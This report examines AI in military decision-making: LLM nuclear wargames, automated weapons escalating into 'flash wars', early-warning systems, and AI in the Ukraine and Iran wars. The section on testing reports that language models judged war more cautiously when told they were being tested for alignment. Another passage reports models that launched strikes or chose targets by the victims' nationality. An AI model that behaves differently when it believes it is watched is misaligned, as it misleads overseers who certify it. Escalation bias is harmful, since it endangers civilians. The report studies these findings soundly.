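Touchent ran the last-round question in four languages. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two states were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Language made little difference when Alpha was losing, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead, in 13 per cent of runs compared with 53 per cent in English. The five models that launched most readily in English also did so in Japanese.

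Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to think in, to test whether the language of the question or of the reasoning made the difference. When the question was in English, the model launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. But the instruction to reason in English had by itself raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, almost as much as the gap between the two reasoning languages.

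In Japanese, Claude often brought up the moral cost of a strike or the millions who would die, although the question mentioned neither. In English, runs that used the same moral vocabulary ended in a launch less often (1 of 13) than runs that didn't (11 of 17). Touchent thinks that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its focus on survivors, may have shaped how the models reason in that language, which is plausible but untested. A Claude model also translated the questions, which could have affected the results for Claude but not those for Gemini.

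Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, did little to restrain his models. Touchent's results suggest that some models have learned something like the taboo, and that the language and framing of a question determine whether it affects their answers.

### Do models behave better when they are being tested?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than any Payne used. Each question included five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each rated low or high. Half of the time, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" before the question.

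With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and every model's score went down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 27 to almost zero, so it refused nearly every war regardless of the facts.

The sentence also changed which factor affected the scores most. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims mattered most for 12 with it. Chupilkin found that this shift came mostly from a drop in the weight of success and public support. After adjusting for the lower scores overall, he found no clear increase in the weight of civilian deaths.

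The models may behave well when they know someone is checking. A more innocent explanation is that the sentence led them to give more weight to human values, as an officer might weigh a plan differently after a reminder about the laws of war. Chupilkin can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "human values". In either case, an armed force that tests a model with questions that are obviously about safety may approve one that will judge war differently when used at headquarters.

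### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated Payne's full game with the models of late 2026. Fitoussi (2026) ran a small, informal test and described it on a writer's personal website in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. Models were told that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians, and that destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It attacked 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States against China, and never when the countries were swapped.

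The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, although the same company makes all three. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi attacked most of the time regardless of the victims' nationality. The exact numbers mean little because they come from so few runs of one scenario, but a difference between 0 and 27 out of 32 is far too large to be chance. Simulations that use invented countries like Alpha and Beta can hide this effect, which would matter in a real crisis.

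### Are these games evidence about war?

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, think people have drawn the wrong lessons from such experiments. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames exist to study human judgement. Players bring their careers, loyalties and fears to the game, and the discussion afterwards reveals why they acted as they did. Replacing the players with language models produces data about language models, and treating it as data about how people would fight is, in their words, a "category error".

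They also aren't surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is far less writing about how to stop a nuclear war or live with defeat. States exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it. Officials keep their doubts for private meetings, and records of those meetings aren't in the models' training data.

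This explanation fits one result well, because a model that had learned from public statements should threaten often and strike rarely, as the models in the nuclear benchmark did. It explains the differences between models less well, since they were presumably all trained on the same classics. Panda and Reddie also misread Payne on one point. They credit him with the idea that training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, makes models escalate. Payne suggests that this training taught GPT-5.2 restraint, and that the deadlines overcame that restraint.

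League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between AI leaders of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The title continues "We Don't Know", which also fairly describes the field. The game's rules, the training texts, the later training and the wording of the instructions could all contribute to escalation, and hardly any experiments have varied one of them while holding the others constant.

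Payne agrees with much of the criticism. He describes his subject as "machine psychology" and says that the models are useful for studying human crises only once researchers know where the models' reasoning differs from ours. The criticism weakens his claims about strategic theory more. For instance, opponents stepped down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action, which he treats as a challenge to the theory of deterrence. But stepping down in his game meant losing territory, and no one died if the opponent carried on, so a human leader in a real crisis might decide very differently.

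His findings about the models themselves are more convincing. Under the same rules, three models each behaved in a distinct way, and one became far more dangerous when it faced a deadline. Armed forces can buy these models, so the findings matter whether or not they also apply to people.

### What this means for a model that only advises

None of these researchers proposes letting a language model order a nuclear strike. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark and also sells planning software to the Pentagon, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions. A model is more likely to have the role it has in the strait, where the president asks it for options and then chooses for herself.

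Suppose a neighbouring country has sunk a ship and given a leader 48 hours to withdraw her convoys, and an aide includes the ultimatum when asking a language model for advice. GPT-5.2's record suggests that mentioning the deadline could make the advice much more aggressive, so a staff that tries several wordings should leave the deadline out of at least one.

The aide should also ask each version more than once. Imagine that a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If a single official asks it once, there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat will appear in the advice. If five ministries each ask it separately, the chance that at least one of them gets that answer is

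1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

A minister who wanted to make the threat could therefore often find a machine's support for it without even rewording the question.

An adviser can also do harm by leaving out options. If a model lists four responses to the ultimatum and all of them are forms of pressure, the president may not notice that a limited pause in the convoys is missing. Payne's models ignored concessions that were on their list of options, so it would be unwise to rely on a similar model to suggest one. The aide can require the list to include at least one concession, with an honest estimate of what the president would give up and what the neighbour might give in return.

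Such advice might not always be warlike. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers about crises. Too much restraint could also mislead a president. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 kept expecting its opponents to hold back, and it lost.

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. For now, Matlin would use such games only to look for failures in models that will influence decisions. That is a sensible use of Payne's game, and it avoids most of Panda and Reddie's objection because such a test is meant to produce data about the model.

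Games between models cannot measure how a human leader responds to their advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could make leaders' blind spots worse and overload them with information during a crisis. But a president might also recognize a bad recommendation at once. Panda and Reddie suggest letting language models assist human players in wargames, for example by working out how the enemy might respond. If half the teams played the same crisis with such an assistant and half without, comparing their decisions would show whether the advice changed what people did.

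## Can automated decisions start or widen a war nobody chose?

If a country's automated forces exchange fire with a neighbour's before anyone calls the president, she has no chance to question the decision to fire, as she could question a language model's advice. A fight over one drone could then bring in the neighbour's larger ally, although no leader had decided to widen the war.

### How a tactical decision becomes a strategic one

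A tactical decision becomes strategic when it changes what leaders believe about the other side or which choices they have left. Montgomery recounts that in 2016 an American destroyer sailed within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese-held reef, and China immediately sent three warships and two fighter jets. A mistaken shot then would have left both governments only minutes to decide whether it was an attack.

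The choice of target can also mislead the other side. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines NATO fighting a Russian invasion force in the Baltics around 2030. NATO swarms of autonomous weapons attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO wants to weaken Russia's conventional forces, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same kinds of radars and command networks. Russia might conclude that NATO was trying to disable its nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use them while it still could.

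Johnson wrote a longer story of this kind for the European Leadership Network, about a war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones, low on power and out of contact with their controllers, attack and cripple an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon responds by bombing the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China then strikes American bases in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high in the air off Hawaii. Leaders make most of the later decisions in the story, but they make them in response to the drone attack.

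### Two automated forces in the strait

Suppose the neighbour in the strait has automated its coastal defences too, and both sides let their systems return fire without approval. One night, a patrol drone from the president's side turns to avoid a storm.

| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | The drone comes within four kilometres of the coast | Avoid bad weather |
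| 02:14:10 | A coastal battery fires a missile at it | Fire at any drone within five kilometres |
| 02:14:15 | An escort ship detects the launch and sends the battery's position to armed drones | Treat any launch towards the convoy as an attack |
| 02:15:30 | The drones destroy the battery and its radar | Attack any launcher that has fired |
| 02:15:40 | Other batteries fire all their anti-ship missiles | If radars fail, fire before the enemy destroys the missiles |
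| 02:18:00 | One missile hits a frigate and kills 30 sailors | Attack the largest warship in range |

An officer reaches the president by phone at 02:20. Every program has followed its instructions, and a sensible officer might have approved each rule. Someone who knew about both the storm and the neighbour's five-kilometre rule could have guessed what was happening, but nobody on either side knew about both.

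Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called systems "tightly coupled" when their parts react to one another so fast that people have little time to contain a fault. The two opposing forces in the strait have become one tightly coupled system, although nobody designed them to work together.

How far such an exchange goes depends on how likely each shot is to draw another. If that probability is *r* and never changes, a first shot leads on average to a total of

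1/(1 − *r*)

shots. When people answer half of all shots, the average is two. When machines answer 95 per cent of them, it is 20. The chance of reaching at least ten shots rises from about 0.2 per cent to 63 per cent.

Automation also makes the fighting harder to stop. In a slower crisis, the neighbour might hold its fire for an hour to show it wanted to talk. Laird warns in his RAND commentary that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to a lull by attacking harder.

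The president still has to decide what to do about the frigate. Machines have started a battle, but it becomes a wider war only if she or the neighbour's leader continues it. However, she now has to explain the deaths of 30 sailors, and may find it hard to tell the public that it was a misunderstanding.

### The stock market did something similar in 2010

On 6 May 2010 a trader wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American stock market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that each minute sold contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 4,500 if a panic raised the volume to 50,000. The program therefore sold faster as the market became less able to absorb the sales.

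Other automated systems reacted, and the market lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51 (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

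Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war". The market recovered from its crash, but the deaths of the 30 sailors are permanent. Regulators responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but Scharre points out in an article summarised by CNAS (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe. A stock exchange can halt buyers and sellers alike, but nobody in the strait can stop both forces at once.

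In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them, so a battle at sea can't move as fast as a market. Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that defenders have to let machines respond to them, because waiting for a person would cause critical delays.

A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined one in which neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, but American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange without being sure what caused the crisis. Software that only delivers warnings and recommendations could hurry leaders into a decision they would have rejected a day later.

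### How much does a person reduce the risk?

Suppose each side has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of a false alarm that makes its weapons fire. A 90-day crisis gives the two sides 180 chances between them, so the probability of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.999^180 ≈ 0.165

or about 16.5 per cent. If a person on each side catches nine false alarms in ten, the daily chance falls to one in 10,000, and the total becomes

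1 − 0.9999^180 ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent.

This assumes that the person has time to check every alarm. If they have time to check only half, and the rest lead straight to firing, the risk over 90 days is about 9.4 per cent. Most of the benefit of having a person check is lost, even though that person judges alarms as well as before.

The calculation also assumes that the daily risk stays the same and that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions would probably fail in a real crisis, since more aircraft would be flying, both sides would be jamming radars, and a mistake by one side could trigger one by the other. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, though Patriot's record in 2003 shows that such errors happen. The calculation leaves out a drawback of having a person there, who will sometimes reject a true warning.

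### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. In the game, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of autonomous systems, and China also relied on a central AI to support its decisions.

In the game, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes it, the United States and Japan held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched at first, but its AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the blockade, and it failed.

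China next used submarines and drones to stop Japanese shipping, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

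RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Sasakawa's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, while its opponents saw the attacks as part of a campaign they had to stop. A blockade also leaves time for the two sides to talk, so slower machines alone might not have prevented the deaths.

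RAND also compared mixes of people and machines. It judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people have time to think and the loss of machines is easier to accept. It judged the mix most dangerous when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the allies were closer to the first mix and China to the second. The safer arrangement also put the allies at a military disadvantage, because their caution let China choose when to escalate.

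This was one exploratory game, and different players might have ended it differently. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on randomised crisis games from 2023 in which the level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The two results may be compatible, since people can choose the same strategy with or without AI and still lose control of how machines carry it out.

### Petrov's decision

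On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen.

There was also a statistical reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a severe crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. An officer who dismissed alarms as Petrov did would usually be right in calm times but usually wrong in that crisis.

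Better software wouldn't remove this difficulty, because nobody can measure the chance of an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that developers would have to train a warning program on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. He also worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine too much to question it, or that a government might remove the officer altogether.

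### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union also built a system to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not reach the leadership, it gave officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers there would launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles.

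Perimeter was only partly automatic. Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active.

A system like this could make a leader less hasty. If retaliation is certain even after the leader's death, there is less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But the sensors would have registered a nuclear accident that also cut communications as an attack, and only the officers in the bunker could then have prevented a launch. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build a "dead hand" of its own.

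### Would people believe an automated nuclear threat?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, because carrying them out would probably be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer is similarly trying to force the opponent to back down.

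Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

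| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for a NATO response? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

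The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the two versions. In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed a NATO response to the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one.

The politicians' answers are the most puzzling because they thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Each politician read both versions, while members of the public read only one, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable.

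The experiments probably overstate how well such a threat would work, because a real government would struggle to prove that its system was switched on. A software setting is harder for other states to observe than a fleet leaving port. The threat would also endanger the country making it. If the system had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, leaving it on for 90 days would carry an 8.6 per cent chance of launching a nuclear weapon by mistake.

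### Who has promised to keep people in control?

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made theirs in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China made one in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi. Horowitz still listed these four in spring 2026.

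Russia has not made such a pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. It also has a history of partly automated launch, and in 2018 Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

The promises are hard to check from outside, and they vary in scope. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the information a president receives as well as the launch. A promise that covered only the launch would not have helped Petrov, who had to judge a warning. None of these promises would have slowed the exchange in the strait, where nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

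### Why each side delegates because the other might

Both governments in the strait might prefer to leave decisions about firing to people, yet still hand them to machines. Suppose the president's advisers score the possible outcomes for her side like this:

| | Neighbour keeps people in charge | Neighbour delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps people in charge** | 3 | 0 |
| **She delegates** | 2 | 1 |

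The best outcome is that neither side delegates. Delegating alone gives her an advantage in speed but adds the risk of accidents, so it scores only 2. The worst outcome is to face a faster enemy with slow forces. If *q* is the probability that the neighbour delegates, her two options are worth:

Keep people in charge: 3(1 − *q*)

Delegate: 2(1 − *q*) + *q*

Delegating is better once *q* exceeds one half. The neighbour's advisers can make the same calculation about her, so a rumour that either side is automating could lead both to do it. If the speed advantage were large enough to raise the payoff of 2 to 4, she would do better to delegate whatever the neighbour did, and reassurance would no longer help.

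In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes how each side has to go faster to keep up with the other. As an example of how governments handle this pressure, the Arms Control Association cites a US commission that urged the armed forces to be ready for military AI by 2025, and warned that unchecked global use of AI weapons could cause unintended escalation. Only four pages of the commission's 756-page report covered ways to reduce that danger.

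Laird expected Russia, which has less money for AI, to rely more on nuclear weapons and very fast missiles instead of trying to match American autonomous weapons. That would leave leaders even less time in a crisis.

Horowitz thinks states feel the least pressure to automate in dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because they can wait before acting. AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy find missile trucks and submarines, but he doubts this will be easy. The trucks move while the attacker's missiles are in flight, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors.

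### Could machines make a crisis safer?

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data because they expected an attack. A program doesn't panic and would not have made that mistake for that reason, but if its rule is badly chosen, it will apply that rule every time, as the coastal batteries did in the strait.

Better information could also help leaders avoid mistakes. Horowitz points out that faster detection of a missile launch could give them more time to think. If a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and people need six to confirm the warning, the president has six minutes left to decide. Software that confirms the warning in two minutes would give her ten. This is a strong argument for using AI in early warning, provided that a person still makes the decision and the software's confirmation is reliable.

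Horowitz also argues that armed forces want weapons that work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. This makes a fully automatic nuclear launch system unlikely in most countries. The argument is less reassuring about conventional weapons, since Patriot crews switched to automatic mode when Scuds arrived too quickly for them.

Leaders can build pauses into automated forces. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests borrowing circuit breakers from the stock market. Enemies would find it hard to agree on a shared circuit breaker, but Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, which would give states a forum to share information about such systems. If the neighbour had known that drones might turn towards the coast in a storm, it might have chosen a different rule.

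The president could also add a pause without any agreement. Her ships could keep shooting down incoming missiles automatically but would need a person's approval to attack the launcher. Suppose this cuts the chance that her side returns fire from 95 to 20 per cent, while the neighbour's stays at 95. The average exchange then shrinks from 20 shots to about 1.5 if the neighbour fires first, and to about 2.4 if her side does. The drawback is that if the first missile were the start of a deliberate attack, the neighbour's battery could fire again while an officer was still deciding.

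## Does automated decision-making favour attackers and the strongest states?

A government that fears a faster enemy has a reason to delegate decisions to machines even if it would rather not. The strength of that reason depends on what advantage faster and better decisions bring. In 2018, Payne predicted that AI would reshape the balance of power, change the risks of using force, favour attack over defence, and help its owners at every intensity of conflict. The wars in Ukraine and Iran now offer evidence on all four predictions.

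### Can a small lead bring dominance?

Payne reasoned that small advantages in the speed and accuracy of decisions add up, so the best algorithm might comprehensively defeat all the others. By contrast, even a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a much stronger state.

Suppose better software gives the president's forces in the strait a 55 per cent chance of winning each engagement. If the engagements are independent, they have about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 engagements, and more than a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001. The software lead could also grow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state with better AI could use it to develop the next generation faster, until its rivals could hardly catch up.

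The sum assumes that the enemy doesn't adapt, and it counts engagements rather than wars. In Iran, winning engagements was very different from winning the war. After a month, Axios judged in *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026) that the United States and Israel were dominating at sea, in the air and on land. In April the White House announced in *Peace Through Strength* (2026) that American forces had met their objectives in 38 days, and that Iran had agreed to a ceasefire and to reopening the Strait of Hormuz. In July Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and that the strait was effectively blockaded.

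Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Some analysts consider the strikes more successful. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites Lance Gordon's argument that they have limited Iran's military reach indefinitely, much as the United States contained Iraq after 1991.

The Iran war is a poor test of Payne's claim about small leads, because the United States would have been far stronger even without AI. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, and neither has gained a decisive advantage from software, perhaps partly because the technology spreads quickly. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial Nvidia computer, and anyone can download language models that are only months behind the best ones. Payne expected technical barriers to keep military AI mainly in advanced industrial states. That looks wrong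 for drones, but more plausible for systems like Maven, which also need satellites, secret intelligence and trained staff.

### Do lower casualties make force easier to use?

Payne thought AI would reduce the risks of fighting for states reluctant to lose soldiers, but he called the overall effect on war unclear. Lower expected casualties could lead to some wars and deter others. Suppose the president thinks reopening the strait is worth at most 100 of her sailors' lives. If her staff expects 150 sailors to die in a crewed operation, she won't order it, but she might order an uncrewed one in which they expect 40 deaths. A neighbour who knows this might not attack her ships in the first place.

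American losses in Iran have been low for a war of this size. *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026) reports that by the end of October, 23 service members had died, 11 of them by enemy fire, and enemy fire had wounded 865. AI probably helped keep losses low. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of the Air Force's special operations command, who said that AI had cut the time for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But the United States could already strike from a safe distance, since Tomahawk missiles have been a mainstay of its air campaigns since 1991, as *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) notes.

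None of this shows that President Trump went to war because he expected few American deaths. The early figures were also a poor guide to what followed. *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran* (Turse, 2026) counted 436 American dead and wounded in the 18 weeks before the government declared the first operation over on 7 July, and 444 in the next 12 weeks. The average rose from about 24 a week to 37, although the first period included a ceasefire. A leader who starts a war expecting few casualties may therefore underestimate how many will follow after the first month.

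### Does attack gain on defence?

Payne gave two reasons for expecting AI to favour attackers. First, an attacker chooses when and where to strike, and fast machines might turn that initiative into victory before the defender can respond. Second, loss aversion helps defenders, who are fighting for what they already hold, but a machine need not be loss-averse.

Suppose the neighbour holds an islet in the strait that each side values at 250 soldiers' lives. By the standard estimates from prospect theory, the president's commanders, who see the islet as a possible gain, would accept only about 100 deaths to take it. The neighbour's commanders, who see it as a possible loss, would accept 250 to keep it. If machines without loss aversion advised both sides, both would accept 250. This would remove the attacker's handicap without giving it an advantage over the defender.

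This mechanism is still an inference. Language models show some loss aversion, though less than people, and political leaders can overrule a machine that recommends heavy losses. The attacker's software also does not change the enemy's attachment. Some writers summarised in Small Wars Journal expect Iran's ability to endure the war to outlast American political will, as North Vietnam's did.

In Ukraine's ground war, cheap drones have often helped the defender. Myre (2026) reports in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* that the front is more than 700 miles long and has barely moved in four years. Most casualties occur in a band 10 to 20 miles wide along the front, where drones target anything that moves.

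Suppose a group of soldiers has to cross 20 kilometres of this zone, and drones have a 5 per cent chance of hitting it in each kilometre. The group gets across unhit about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). If better guidance doubles the drones' chance to 10 per cent, the group gets across unhit about 12 per cent of the time. Defenders face drones too, but they can stay underground while attackers have to move.

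Attackers have adapted by making themselves harder to find. A Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers were trying to slip through in groups of two to four (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*). Attackers also target drone crews first. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive north of Sloviansk. Preparations began in May, and Ukrainian forces cut off supplies to the drone operators and electronic warfare crews who were central to the Russian defence. In the autumn they quickly retook a substantial area, but advanced only 10 to 15 kilometres.

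The ability to find and hit targets quickly helps both an attacker who bombs from the air and a defender who waits for an army to advance. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, so the stalemate there is better evidence about cheap drones than about machine decisions. More autonomy could strengthen the defence further. If drones could patrol without crews nearby, an operation like Vivaldi would lose its most important target.

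### Stronger at every level, but still at war

Nuclear weapons are useful only in the most extreme conflicts, whereas AI can help with anything from a border patrol to a nuclear war. Payne thought this could give states with AI "escalation dominance" over enemies without it, meaning that they would win at every level of violence, so their enemies would gain nothing by raising the level.

The first half of this prediction has come true, since armed forces already use AI for single drone strikes, air campaigns and much in between. The second half fits Iran less well. Iran couldn't match American airpower, but it could make the war expensive by attacking shipping, and more bombing didn't solve that problem. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* notes that as the war continued, the target list increasingly included sites that civilians also used.

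Goldfarb and Lindsay had expected that an enemy who can't beat a machine's predictions would attack what the machine depends on. It might corrupt the data, spread disinformation, divide an alliance, or persuade the public that the war is illegitimate. They also think AI could cause political trouble inside the stronger state. If more officers and officials have to supply judgements for its systems, more of them can delay a decision or shape it to suit their own interests.

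Several of these pressures have appeared in the Iran war. O'Connor reports that American support for the war was falling, and that Trump and his vice-president acknowledged it had probably contributed to their party's election defeats in November. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations cited AI when he accused the United States of aggression. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) predicted repeated rounds of fighting without a decisive victory or a lasting peace.

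That matches the long, indecisive war that Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted, but it doesn't show that AI prolonged the fighting. The United States fought long wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan without such software. The outdated database entry behind the Minab strike also isn't an example of an enemy corrupting data.

### Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has some protection even against a much stronger rival. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still limit how much the United States can coerce it. If AI could find those weapons, the strongest state would gain far more power than any targeting program has given it so far.

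Missile submarines are the hardest to find. Payne imagined swarms of underwater robots that would wait at narrow passages and detect submarines by the tiny distortions they cause in the Earth's magnetic field. The US Navy did something similar from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. According to Asia Times, China is expanding its network of undersea sensors, which could threaten submarines in passages such as the Luzon Strait.

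The open ocean is much harder to search. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are quieter than the sea around them. Their crews can also confuse listeners with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

An attacker would have to find every submarine at once. Suppose the enemy has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds all ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Even at 99 per cent each, the attacker has nearly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

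Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, compared AI with quantum sensors, satellites and other proposed methods of detecting submarines. He found that only AI processing of sounds from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at costs. Today an attacker might spend $10 million on an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a state without such AI would still pay $1 million per missile. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s the leading state might afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to make a disarming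 strike realistic.

For this to happen, the leader would have to stay well ahead for years while it built this equipment, and its rivals would have to neither copy the AI nor find cheap countermeasures. That seems unlikely if software keeps spreading as fast as it does now. But Sanchez's forecast covers decades in which AI may greatly speed up research, so it deserves some caution too.

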